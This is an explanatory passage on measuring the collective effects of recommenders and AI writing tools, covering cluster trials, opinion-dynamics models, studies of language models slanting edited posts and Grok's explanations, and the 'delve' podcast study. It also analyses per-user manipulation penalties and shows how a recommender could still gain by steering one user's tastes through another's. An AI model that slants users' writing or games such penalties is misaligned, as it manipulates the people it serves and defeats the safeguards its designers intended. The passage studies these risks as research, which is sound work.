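Su and Yan use a version of this formula at LinkedIn to measure how a new feed affects people who write posts. The writers' own feeds don't change, so a is zero and only their viewers' treatment matters. With individual assignment, a trial would show no effect on writers, however large the real effect was. If imperfect clusters gave treated writers 80% treated viewers and control writers 20%, the trial would show 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of the effect. Su and Yan can then correct the result by dividing it by 0.6, as long as viewers' effects simply add up and don't spread further.

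When a and s have the same sign, a trial that doesn't fully separate the groups gives an estimate that is too close to zero. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that this is usual in social media research. Someone who switches to a chronological feed, for example, still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues apply this to a group of experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. The experiments changed individual users' feeds or had people leave the platform, and mostly found small or unclear effects on political attitudes. Some people took the results as evidence that the platforms have little effect on polarisation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that almost everyone around the participants carried on as before, which is also Felton's objection to trials of quitting alone.

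They contrast these trials with a later experiment on X, in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in participants' feeds. That experiment found stronger effects on how people felt about the other party. This may be because the extension acted on the posts themselves, including those that came through friends, so less of the original treatment reached participants that way. But the platform and intervention also differed, which could explain the result just as well.

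Bak-Coleman and colleagues give plausible mechanisms and examples, but they don't count how many trials err in each direction. In any particular trial, s may also be close to zero.

### When the error goes the other way

If a and s have opposite signs, an individual trial overstates the effect of treating everyone, and if s is larger in magnitude, the trial also gets the direction wrong. For students on TikTok, a = $55 and s = −$79, so a study of people who leave individually would suggest that TikTok benefits its users, even though the students would pay to get rid of it.

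Competition often has the same result, as it did for creators in the short-video trial described earlier. If a rental site raises prices for half of its homes, guests move to the other half, so the more expensive homes lose many bookings and the cheaper ones gain some. Comparing the two halves exaggerates the effect of raising all prices, because guests would then have no cheaper homes on the site to switch to. Su and Yan cite research at Airbnb in which assigning listings in clusters reduced this kind of bias by 20% or more.

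Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of notes that add a fact-check to a misleading post. In trials, these notes reduce sharing by a fairly large amount. But a model fitted to data from the 2020 US election predicted that they would barely reduce the number of people who see misinformation. Influential accounts spread a post widely before anyone has attached a note, and many posts never get one. Later observations confirmed that the notes came too late to make much difference. A trial in which everyone sees the note before deciding whether to share would not account for late or missing notes.

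For a recommender, the direction depends on whether people move towards or away from one another's tastes, as in the earlier examples with positive and negative g.

### Leaky clusters and small samples

Real friendships don't divide neatly into groups, so some influence always crosses the boundaries. Removing the people with the most outside ties did little to reduce this influence at LinkedIn. Su and Yan report that dropping every writer with more than 20% of their viewing in the opposite group removed 85% of writers but reduced overall leakage from 30.0% to just 28.7%. The removed writers' viewers remained, and they still read posts by other writers in both groups.

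A better method was to remove a few of the worst writers at a time and reassign their viewers after each round. Five rounds reduced the leakage to 17.5% while keeping 83% of the writers. But the remaining writers had smaller networks than average, so Su and Yan had to reweight the results to represent everyone.

Clusters also become outdated as people make new connections. In LinkedIn's job market, the best grouping had 6.65% leakage on the day the engineers made it and 8.45% two weeks later. That increase is small for a two-week trial, but tastes may take months or years to develop, and a trial that long would have more leakage unless researchers kept redrawing the groups.

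Cluster trials are less precise as well, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. If each group has m members and the correlation between two members' outcomes is ρ, the variance of the estimate is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With Kuaishou's average of 5,045 users per cluster, a correlation of only 0.001 would give a factor of about 6, so a million users would provide as much information as about 165,000 independent ones.

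Kuaishou had this problem when measuring whether the sharing features kept people on the platform. After 28 days of the cluster trial, a simple comparison gave an estimated improvement in seven-day retention of 0.169%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.317% to 0.655%. The engineers then used data on people's earlier behaviour to remove most of the variation unrelated to the new features. This changed the estimate to 0.122%, with an interval from 0.001% to 0.244%, which barely excludes zero. Academics who can recruit only a few dozen schools have far less data.

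Researchers can still run such trials outside companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention a field experiment that used Reddit communities as its groups, another that used municipalities, and an ongoing group-level study of social media and teenagers' mental health.

### Changes that reach every group

Felton lists several ways social media could harm teenagers who don't use it. Friends may show them posts, pass on their own distress or leave them out of plans made online. A trial that assigns entire schools could capture much of this, because most of it happens among classmates. It would still miss changes in larger institutions, such as newspapers, that serve both treated and control schools.

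The same limitation affects all the group comparisons above. Kuaishou's treated and control clusters watched videos from the same creators, and Bursztyn and colleagues asked about one campus giving up TikTok while the rest of the world kept it. Colleges still waiting for Facebook in 2005 were a better control group because the site was too new to have changed much beyond the campuses it had reached.

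## Do language models shift the opinions and language of whole populations?

A language model is a program that learns to write by training on a very large collection of text. Hundreds of millions of people use one to draft or polish what they write. If a model slants all of this writing in the same direction, people who don't use the model will still read slanted text, so comparing users with non-users will miss much of the model's effect.

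Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether language models slant the posts they edit, then used mathematics and simulation to work out how such a slant could affect opinion across a social network. They didn't measure a change in any real person's opinion.

### Nine models edit people's posts

Nine models from five families were given human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and feminism. They either turned an argument into a social media post or improved an existing post, with instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

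Five classifier programs scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with known examples from each side. The bias of an edit is the text's score after the edit minus its score before. The main analysis left out edits that switched sides, because users would probably not publish them.

Models from all five families introduced directional biases, which were largely similar across families. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, moved Twitter posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, five out of six. This bias may come partly from tone, if a model asked to improve a post makes it more enthusiastic about whatever it mentions. It isn't simply a preference for one party, since the five topics included both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

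Most edits that switched sides went in the direction of the bias. The table compares Gemma with GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test.

| Topic of the Twitter post | Gemma, against → in favour | Gemma, in favour → against | Luna, against → in favour | Luna, in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
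| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of these edits turn sarcasm into sincere statements. One sarcastic post pretended to be alarmed by ice cracking in summer and included a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model rewrote it as a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice. The post's author would surely notice that change, but a small shift in emphasis is easier to overlook.

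On the Twitter posts, the classifiers together identified the correct side about 87% of the time, and their scores can reflect things other than opinion. In one post, a Christian worries about how often they are asked whether they'll become a vicar. When a larger Gemma model made it livelier, the post's atheism score fell from 0.23 to 0.06, although neither version mentions atheism. Still, when the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, the measured bias moved in the expected direction, so the scores do reflect political slant.

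A model's stated opinion is a poor predictor of its edits. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was only 0.41. For example, the models' statements about atheism were favourable, but their edits tended to go against it.

### How a small bias can grow

To study what happens next, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of opinion dynamics that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an innate opinion, x_i(0), between 0 and 1. At every step, the person averages it with the opinions in other people's posts, as they appear after editing:

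x_i(t+1) = s x_i(0) + (1 − s) Σ_j W_ij f(x_j(t)).

Here s is stubbornness, the weight people give to their innate opinion. W_ij is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, and f is the change that editing makes. The simplest version of f is

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v,

where v is the opinion that editing leaves unchanged. If m is 0.9, each edit moves the expressed opinion a tenth of the way towards v.

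Suppose everyone is equally stubborn, and each person has as much total influence on others as others have on them. Then the average opinion that reaches readers equals the average opinion in people's unedited posts. Without the AI, people influence each other, but the population's average opinion stays at its innate value, A.

With the AI, let D be the long-run shift in the average. The one-off bias, B, is what a single round of editing would do to the innate opinions:

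B = (1 − m)(v − A).

Once the average has settled at A + D, the average edited post expresses A + B + mD. People give these posts a weight of 1 − s, so

D = (1 − s)(B + mD).

Collecting the D terms gives

D = B × (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m)).

The fraction that multiplies B is the amplification factor. For example, let s = 0.3, m = 0.9, v = 0.7 and A = 0.4. The one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the factor is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.89. The average opinion therefore shifts by about 0.057, from 0.4 to 0.457.

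As in the linear example with 1,000 users, the shift builds up in rounds. The average rises by 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021, then by 0.013, then by 0.008, and so on. Each addition is 0.63 times the one before, so 0.63 corresponds to g.

The result depends heavily on stubbornness:

| Stubbornness, s | Amplification factor | Shift in the average | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.142 | 0.542 |
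| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.057 | 0.457 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.027 | 0.427 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.012 | 0.412 |

When s is 0.1, the population moves from mildly against to mildly in favour. When s is 0.5 or more, the long-run shift is smaller than the one-off bias. Amplification requires m(1 − s) > s, so when m = 0.9, s must be below about 0.47.

Gentler editing has a higher amplification factor. If m is 0.5 instead of 0.9 and s stays at 0.3, the one-off bias is 0.15 and the factor is only 1.08. The total shift, about 0.16, is still larger than when m is 0.9, but a greater share of it shows up in a single edit. A test that measures only single edits therefore underestimates the total effect of a subtle editor by a larger proportion than that of a heavy-handed one.

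### What editing does to the writer

In the equation, a person's next opinion depends on their innate opinion and other people's posts, but not on their own posts, so editing Ana's posts can change her opinion only through other people. For example, Ben reads her edited post and changes his mind a little, and Ana later reads what Ben writes.

Ana is one of 1,000 people who all start at 0.4, influence each other equally and use the editor. With the values in the worked example, they all end up at 0.457. If everyone stops using the editor, Ana's opinion falls by 0.057. If only she stops, it falls by about 0.00003, because her posts are a tiny part of what the others read. Almost all of the total effect on Ana is therefore spillover from other people's use of the editor.

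The split is different for a tool that changes what its user reads, such as one that explains other people's posts. Suppose everyone uses such a tool and it slants what they read in the same way. If Ana alone gives it up, she sees the opinions that people actually expressed, and her own opinion falls by 0.017, about 30% of the total effect. The rest remains because the people she reads still use the tool.

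The model may leave out a direct effect of writing with an AI on the writer's own opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted the opinions in their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. If ordinary editing has a similar effect, Ana's own use of the editor matters more than the equation implies. But the assistant was deliberately one-sided and the survey came straight after the writing, so the experiment doesn't show how large or lasting the effect of ordinary editing would be.

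### A simulated Twitter

The formula assumes that everyone uses the editor and that influence is balanced. Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped both assumptions in simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million follower links. They also replaced the straight-line f with curves estimated from Gemma's edits on each topic. The simulated users started with opinions around 0.25 or 0.75, and a fixed fraction of them used the editor for every post.

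On abortion, the average opinion started on the "against" side and moved further towards "in favour" as more people used the editor. Across different levels of stubbornness and mixes of starting opinions, the long-run shift at 60% adoption, compared with none, was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was greatest when starting opinions were almost evenly divided and the bias favoured the smaller side.

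The figure of 8.9 is the highest the researchers found, not a typical value. In the straight-line formula, a factor that high is possible only if s is about 0.1 or lower, meaning people give others roughly nine times as much weight as their own starting view. The researchers chose the values of s themselves and assigned starting opinions at random, whereas real friends often agree. The simulated users also had no sources of information outside the network.

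Smaller Facebook and larger Google Plus networks gave similar results. The simulations show that amplification doesn't depend on the simplifying assumptions behind the formula. They can't show how much a real AI editor has moved opinion on abortion, because nobody measured opinions before and after a platform introduced such a tool. LinkedIn offered a feature for improving posts for more than two years and has since withdrawn it.

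### Grok's explanations on X

A few words of instruction can change which side a language model favors. X's "Explain this post" button prompts the company's model, Grok, to give background on someone else's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions. They applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, all originally from 2016, and collected 1,170 statements. Another language model judged whether each statement supported either side.

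For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the position and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated statements about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the imbalance came from a guideline to provide truthful insights, "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) presents this as evidence that a small decision by a platform can influence public discourse. The audit shows that the decision influenced Grok's statements,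 but it didn't test the effect on readers, and it covered one topic and 78 old posts.

Grok's slant was pro-life, while the editing models had pushed posts about abortion in the pro-choice direction, so language models don't all move a population in the same direction. The abstract of the workshop version of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* describes the biases as easy to control through simple changes to instructions. But creating or redirecting a bias may be easier than removing one, since the nine editing models were biased despite instructions to preserve the user's meaning.

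### Whether writers accept edits and readers respond

A slant spreads as the equation describes only if writers accept the edited text and that text influences readers. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested both steps with people in the United Kingdom.

In the main study, 1,501 writers each gave their opinions on three political proposals and wrote a paragraph about each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their view, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

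About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also made writers seem more alike. Most of the increase in confidence came from people whose own writing had sounded unsure, so the least confident writers caught up with the rest. All three models had broadly the same effects, so choosing a different company's assistant wouldn't avoid them.

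In a follow-up with 7,996 readers, an AI paragraph moved the reader's opinion 1.4 points further towards its position than a human paragraph did. The difference was 2.9 points when the AI version gave a very different impression of the writer, and was not significant when it gave a similar one.

These experiments support both steps, but they show a different kind of bias. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' formula, every edit pulls towards the same point, v, whereas Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people on either side seem more extreme. In the formula, that would require m to be greater than 1. Such edits could push two camps apart without changing the average opinion, so a measure of the average would miss the effect.

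Warning writers about the distortion didn't make them edit more or prefer the AI text less often. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration either. The researchers also generated several versions and chose the one that a trained program predicted would distort the stance least. This cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but writers preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. Companies that want people to like their writing tools therefore have a reason to leave the distortion in.

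AI can also affect how readers see a discussion by summarizing it for them. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people simulated online discussions with AI summaries and found that the summaries could steer their opinions. Some summaries displayed the percentage of commenters who agreed, a popularity signal much like Music Lab's download counts.

In all of these experiments, people responded within minutes to material the researchers had given them. The results don't show whether a reader's 1.4-point shift lasted, or whether a thousand such paragraphs would have a thousand times the effect.

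### Do different models give the same answers?

If every assistant gave different suggestions, their influences might partly cancel out. But *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models give repetitive answers to open-ended questions, and that different models give similar answers. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper reports that the answers formed two main groups, describing time as a river or as a weaver.

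Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. The answers therefore clustered around one idea, though there were also many rarer comparisons. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which naturally have little in common. Researchers often measure similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers and scoring how closely the lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues scored pairs of answers that addressed the same question but expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the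 original paper's threshold for strong similarity. The original paper's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some unusual similarity remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared people's answers with those of 23 models, using the same prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between repeated answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Switching models therefore restores some variety, but not as much as asking different people.

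Even this comparison may exaggerate the gap. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) finds that such scores are sensitive to length. If the models' answers varied less in length than the people's, that alone could make them look more alike.

Similar answers from models also don't necessarily make people more alike, because people can reject or rewrite those answers. Laboratory studies suggest that people often do neither. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made the stories more like one another. Padmakumar and He found less variety among essays that people wrote with a model. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reviews related work and concludes that writing styles converge even when people use models from different companies.

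In the story experiment, each writer has a good reason to accept the model's ideas because their own story improves, but readers who see many stories get less variety. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, prove that something similar can happen over time in a theoretical model, where each person benefits from using AI but everyone's welfare falls as later AI models train on AI output.

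### Code and speech outside the laboratory

Field evidence is more mixed. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined code that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science website, between 2019 and mid-2026. The submissions became more alike in wording. For example, more of them used 42, an old programmers' joke from Douglas Adams's novel, as the starting number for a random process. But Burtch found no evidence that people's approaches to the problems became more alike.

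*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes a similar pattern in Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts. The style became more uniform and less complex, while the core content stayed the same. Researchers who measure only style could therefore mistake more uniform phrasing for more uniform ideas.

Another problem with written text is that a chatbot may have produced it. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) uses unscripted podcasts for this reason. People can't paste a chatbot's sentence into a live conversation, so a change in their speech is better evidence that their own language has changed.

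Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, have done the largest study of this kind, with data that now extend to April 2026. They transcribed about 737,000 hours of spontaneous podcast conversation. To find the words ChatGPT favours, they compared human texts with versions that OpenAI's models had edited. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list.

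ChatGPT spread too quickly to leave an obvious control group of people, so the researchers used other words as controls. For each word, they built a mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that the mixture's frequency closely tracked the word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used the mixture's later frequency to estimate how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. This is an all-off baseline for a word in a population rather than for one person's preferences.

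In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this baseline between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. When the researchers pretended that the release had happened earlier, trying various dates, they found no comparable change.

Interference can also occur between words. If people say "delve" more often, they may say some of the control words less often, which would distort the baseline. The researchers left out the closest synonyms but acknowledge that some interference may remain. The method also can't distinguish between people who picked up a word from ChatGPT and people who picked it up from another podcast, though this doesn't matter for estimating the total effect.

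The rise of "delve" later reversed, and by early 2026 the word was 15% below the baseline in science and technology podcasts. The researchers suggest that people began to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it less. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. In terms of the earlier example, g can change from positive to negative once people notice where a fashion comes from.

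To test whether a chatbot alone can change how somebody speaks, the researchers had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed the pattern. This shows that the habit can outlast the conversation, but the experiment took place in a single session.

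Vocabulary is also an indirect measure of preferences. Someone can start saying "meticulous" without wanting or valuing anything different. The podcast study is good evidence that a language model can affect people's unscripted behaviour, but it doesn't show that their tastes or political views changed.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Models also learn from the people they influence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could fix a population's beliefs in place, including false ones. A user expresses a belief, the developer trains the model on it, and the model repeats it to the user. The user then treats this as independent confirmation, although it comes partly from what the user said earlier.

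Their mathematical model has one AI and n people who are trying to estimate an unknown number. The people never talk to each other, so all influence passes through the AI. At each step, every person gets a new noisy measurement and hears the AI's estimate, which combines what everyone believed before. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 treats the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. The researchers prove that beliefs fail to settle on the truth when

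n λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

Above this threshold, the loop returns more confidence than people put into it. This recycled confidence grows exponentially while people's own evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later measurements. Below the threshold, the recycled confidence fades and everyone eventually finds the right answer.

With 100 people, the condition holds if both weights are just above 0.1, but λ₁ may shrink as the number of users grows, which would make the condition harder to meet. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, so that λ₁ = 1/n, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust usually falls as groups get larger, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

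They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with different views on a controversial topic. Another copy of the model acted as an expert, but its advice only summarized what the 100 believed. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the range. The result illustrates how lock-in could happen, but it is weak evidence that it will, because the simulated people were told how much to trust the expert and a language model may be easier to persuade than a person.

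Qiu and colleagues analysed messages from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over roughly a year. They measured the variety of concepts in these messages, concentrating on those related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one.

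On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could study. Other measures mostly showed the same change, though it was not always statistically significant. The overall trend was less clear, because variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

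The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different requests. What people type into a chatbot also depends on the task they want done, so less varied messages don't necessarily mean less varied beliefs.

None of these studies shows that language models have lastingly changed what people want or value. Qiu and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's replies over a longer period. If it assigned people individually, it would miss spillovers between them, as did the trials in which people quit social media on their own.

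## Do penalties computed user by user miss collective influence?

A per-user penalty can miss spillovers between users for the same reason that an experiment on isolated individuals can. It penalizes a system for moving each user away from that user's own baseline. If the baseline removes the system for that user but keeps it for everyone else, the penalty omits any influence that reaches the user through other people. This influence may be a small part of the system's effect, most of it or all of it.

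Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Farquhar and colleagues tested their 2022 methods on users who influence each other's tastes. The calculations below apply the ideas behind those methods to small, invented populations of such users. These calculations are derivations, not published results. They can show how a penalty fails, but not how often it would fail on a real platform.

### A fifth of the shift

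In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the system directly adds d to each user's liking for techno, and social influence with a strength of 0.8 raises the total effect on each user to 5d. But withdrawing the system from Ana alone lowers her liking by only 1.003d, so a penalty measured against the one-user-off baseline captures only about a fifth of the shift in her liking. The same is true for the other 999 users, so adding up all the penalties doesn't recover the rest.

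Some penalties square the distance so that one large shift is penalized more than several small ones. Squaring makes this problem worse, because each user's penalty is then about d² when it should be 25d². Carroll and colleagues don't square their distance, although they say other measures could easily replace it.

With many users, the share that an unsquared penalty registers is close to 1 − g, where g is the strength of social influence:

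| g | Total effect per user | Share the penalty registers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67d | 150% |
| 0 | d | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2d | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5d | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10d | 10% |

A designer could multiply the penalty by five if g were 0.8 for every taste, but some tastes are probably more social than others. Suppose g is 0.8 for techno, which people play at parties, and 0 for ambient music, which they listen to alone. The recommender can add d to everyone's liking for either genre. It gains one point of engagement for each point of liking and is penalized two points for each point of distance.

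| Genre it promotes | Engagement gained per user | Net gain, one-user-off baseline | Net gain, all-off baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient | d | −d | −d |
| Techno | 5d | about 3d | −5d |

With the one-user-off baseline, the penalty outweighs the gain from shifting the private taste but not the gain from shifting the shared one. Training on this objective would therefore favour tastes that spread from person to person. Multiplying the penalty by five would remove the net gain from shifting the taste for techno, but it would also raise the penalty for shifting someone's liking for ambient music by d to 10d.

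### What a model of one user learns

In the example of 1,000 users, a model can also learn the one-user-off baseline by accident. Suppose Carroll and colleagues trained their model, which has no term for other users, on records from after everyone had reached 7, with d = 1 and each user's own component at 0.4. Simulating random slates for Ana would remove the recommender's direct push, but the other users' influence, 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, would remain in the model's estimate of how tastes develop without the recommender. The model would estimate Ana's natural liking as 0.4 + 5.6 = 6, when the all-off baseline is 2.

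The model would also give 6 for everyone else. Each of these baselines is correct only if the other 999 users are still at 7, so the thousand baselines can't all be true at once. If everybody were at 6, other people's influence would be only 4.8, and each user would be at 5.2.

Carroll and colleagues' cruder baseline, the user's initial tastes, does better for some users. If people join one at a time and their tastes settle before the next person arrives, the first user joins at 2 and eventually reaches 7, so a penalty on distance from initial tastes captures all 5 points of the effect. The last user has already picked up techno from the other 999 and joins at about 6, so the penalty captures only about 1 of the 5 points. This baseline would also penalize changes that had nothing to do with the recommender.

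Newer methods still model users separately. *Recommendation World Models for Future-State Control* (2026) describes a recommender designed to steer towards a chosen future state, such as a certain mix of categories, without losing much usefulness. The recommender summarises one user's history as a state, then predicts the next state from that state and the slate of items shown. The prediction equation has no term for what other users see or do.

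### A norm that no single user sustains

In the linear example, the penalty is at least nonzero. Now suppose that 100 people come to want techno at weddings if the recommender serves at least 50 of them, and otherwise none do. The recommender serves all 100. Withdrawing it from any one person leaves 99, well above the threshold, so nobody's wishes change. Every per-user penalty against the one-user-off baseline is therefore zero, even though withdrawing the recommender from everyone would leave nobody wanting techno at weddings.

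Multiplying a penalty of zero can't help, because the result is still zero. The penalty also behaves oddly near the threshold. The table counts one point for each person whose wishes differ from the baseline.

| People served | Want techno at weddings | Sum of per-user penalties | Change from the all-off baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 51 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
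| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the recommender serves exactly 50 people, withdrawing it from any one of them ends the norm, so each of the 50 counts as having shifted. Serving one more person removes the entire penalty and leaves the norm in place. Training a system to avoid the penalty would therefore create an incentive to serve more than 50 people.

Real norms probably don't have such a sharp and certain threshold. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Withdrawing one of the 100 people then ends the norm only if the threshold is exactly 100, which has a probability of 1 in 100. Each person's expected shift is 0.01, and the penalties add up to 1. The true change is still 100, so the total penalty is now 1% of it.

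### Parfit on what people do together

The norm has the same structure as a puzzle in ethics. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that two people shoot him at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, given that the other also fired. If only the effects of each single act matter, neither did anything wrong, which Parfit considers absurd.

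Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" lists this way of counting as the second mistake. He proposes that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. A designer makes a similar mistake by concluding from 100 penalties of zero that the recommender has changed nothing.

The proposal needs a rule for who belongs to the group. If the two shooters and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, Parfit would have lived, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore picks out the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. There isn't always a single smallest group, as in another example where five people stand on a platform to save a hundred miners and four would have been enough.

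The same problem arises on a larger scale with the wedding norm. Ending the norm requires withdrawing the recommender from 51 of the 100 people, and any 51 will do. There are about 10^29 such groups, so this rule can't identify which users' recommendations sustain the norm.

### Parfit's change of mind

Parfit (1988) withdrew the argument in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*. He had come to think that the effects of single acts are enough, as long as we count small chances and small effects on many people. He also thought that appealing to groups leads back to single acts, because deciding who belongs to a group often requires asking whose acts have real effects.

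In one of his examples, many people each add a pint of water to a cart that will supply the same number of thirsty men. With a thousand of each, one pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, but the men together still receive a full pint. If the cart is already full, another pint overflows, so there is no reason to add it.

In the linear example, Parfit's later method captures the influence that the penalty misses, because it also counts the tiny changes that Ana's departure causes in the other 999 users, which bring the total to 5d. The method also works when the threshold is uncertain. Withdrawing one person has a 1 in 100 chance of changing all 100 people, so the expected change is 1 person. Over 100 such withdrawals, the expected changes add up to 100 people, the true total. In both cases, a designer could consider users one at a time, but would have to count each withdrawal's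 effects on everyone.

The method doesn't recover the norm when the threshold is known to be 50, because the cart is then already full and withdrawing one person affects nobody. For separate people in this position, Parfit thinks blame depends on their motives and on what they had reason to believe. If the two shooters had agreed to shoot, for example, each acted wrongly in making the agreement, because that made the other more likely to shoot.

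With a recommender, though, one company decides to serve all 100 users, instead of 100 people deciding separately. The norm is the effect of that one decision. So even if Parfit's later view is right, it gives the company no reason to divide its decision into 100 parts and call each part harmless.

Philosophers still disagree. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, partly defends the original argument. On this account, each act can be causally connected to the harm even if it made no difference to the outcome, and that connection may be what makes the act wrong. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, examines the same problem for climate change, where one person's drive may make no difference. A collection of preprints from the Institute for Futures Studies (2024) includes work on whether collective duties can rest on individual ones. These disputes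 mainly concern what separate people owe each other, so a company can judge its own deployment before they are resolved.

### Steering Ana through Ben

Path-specific objectives ignore any effect of an action that passes through the delicate state, so their protection depends on whose tastes that state includes.

Suppose a designer applies the method one user at a time. To score Ana's clicks, the designer replaces Ana's actual tastes with the tastes Ana would have had under default recommendations, and leaves everyone else's recommendations as they are. This cuts the path from Ana's recommendations through Ana's tastes to the reward. It leaves another path open:

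recommendations to Ben → Ben's tastes → Ana's tastes → Ana's clicks.

In the table of Ana's potential outcomes, her liking for techno without the recommender is 6 if Ben has the recommender and 2 if he doesn't. Each pure techno track she picks therefore scores 6 points if the recommender has changed Ben's taste, and 2 otherwise. The recommender gains 4 points per track from Ana by steering Ben, even though the objective was meant to remove any gain from steering.

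The one-user-off baseline also breaks Farquhar and colleagues' rule that a baseline must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored, because Ana's baseline depends on Ben's tastes, which the recommender's actions have changed. The designer would also be treating Ben inconsistently, by counting his clicks as if the recommender had never changed his tastes while using his changed tastes to compute Ana's baseline.

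Farquhar and colleagues point out that using people's actual tastes in the score gives back the ordinary objective, with all its incentives. In the 1,000-user example, turning the system off for one user gives a baseline of 6, much closer to the actual 7 than to the 2 from turning it off for everyone. In the wedding example, the baseline is identical to the actual tastes when everyone is served, so a path-specific objective with that baseline would be the same as the ordinary objective.

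### How many routes the method leaves open

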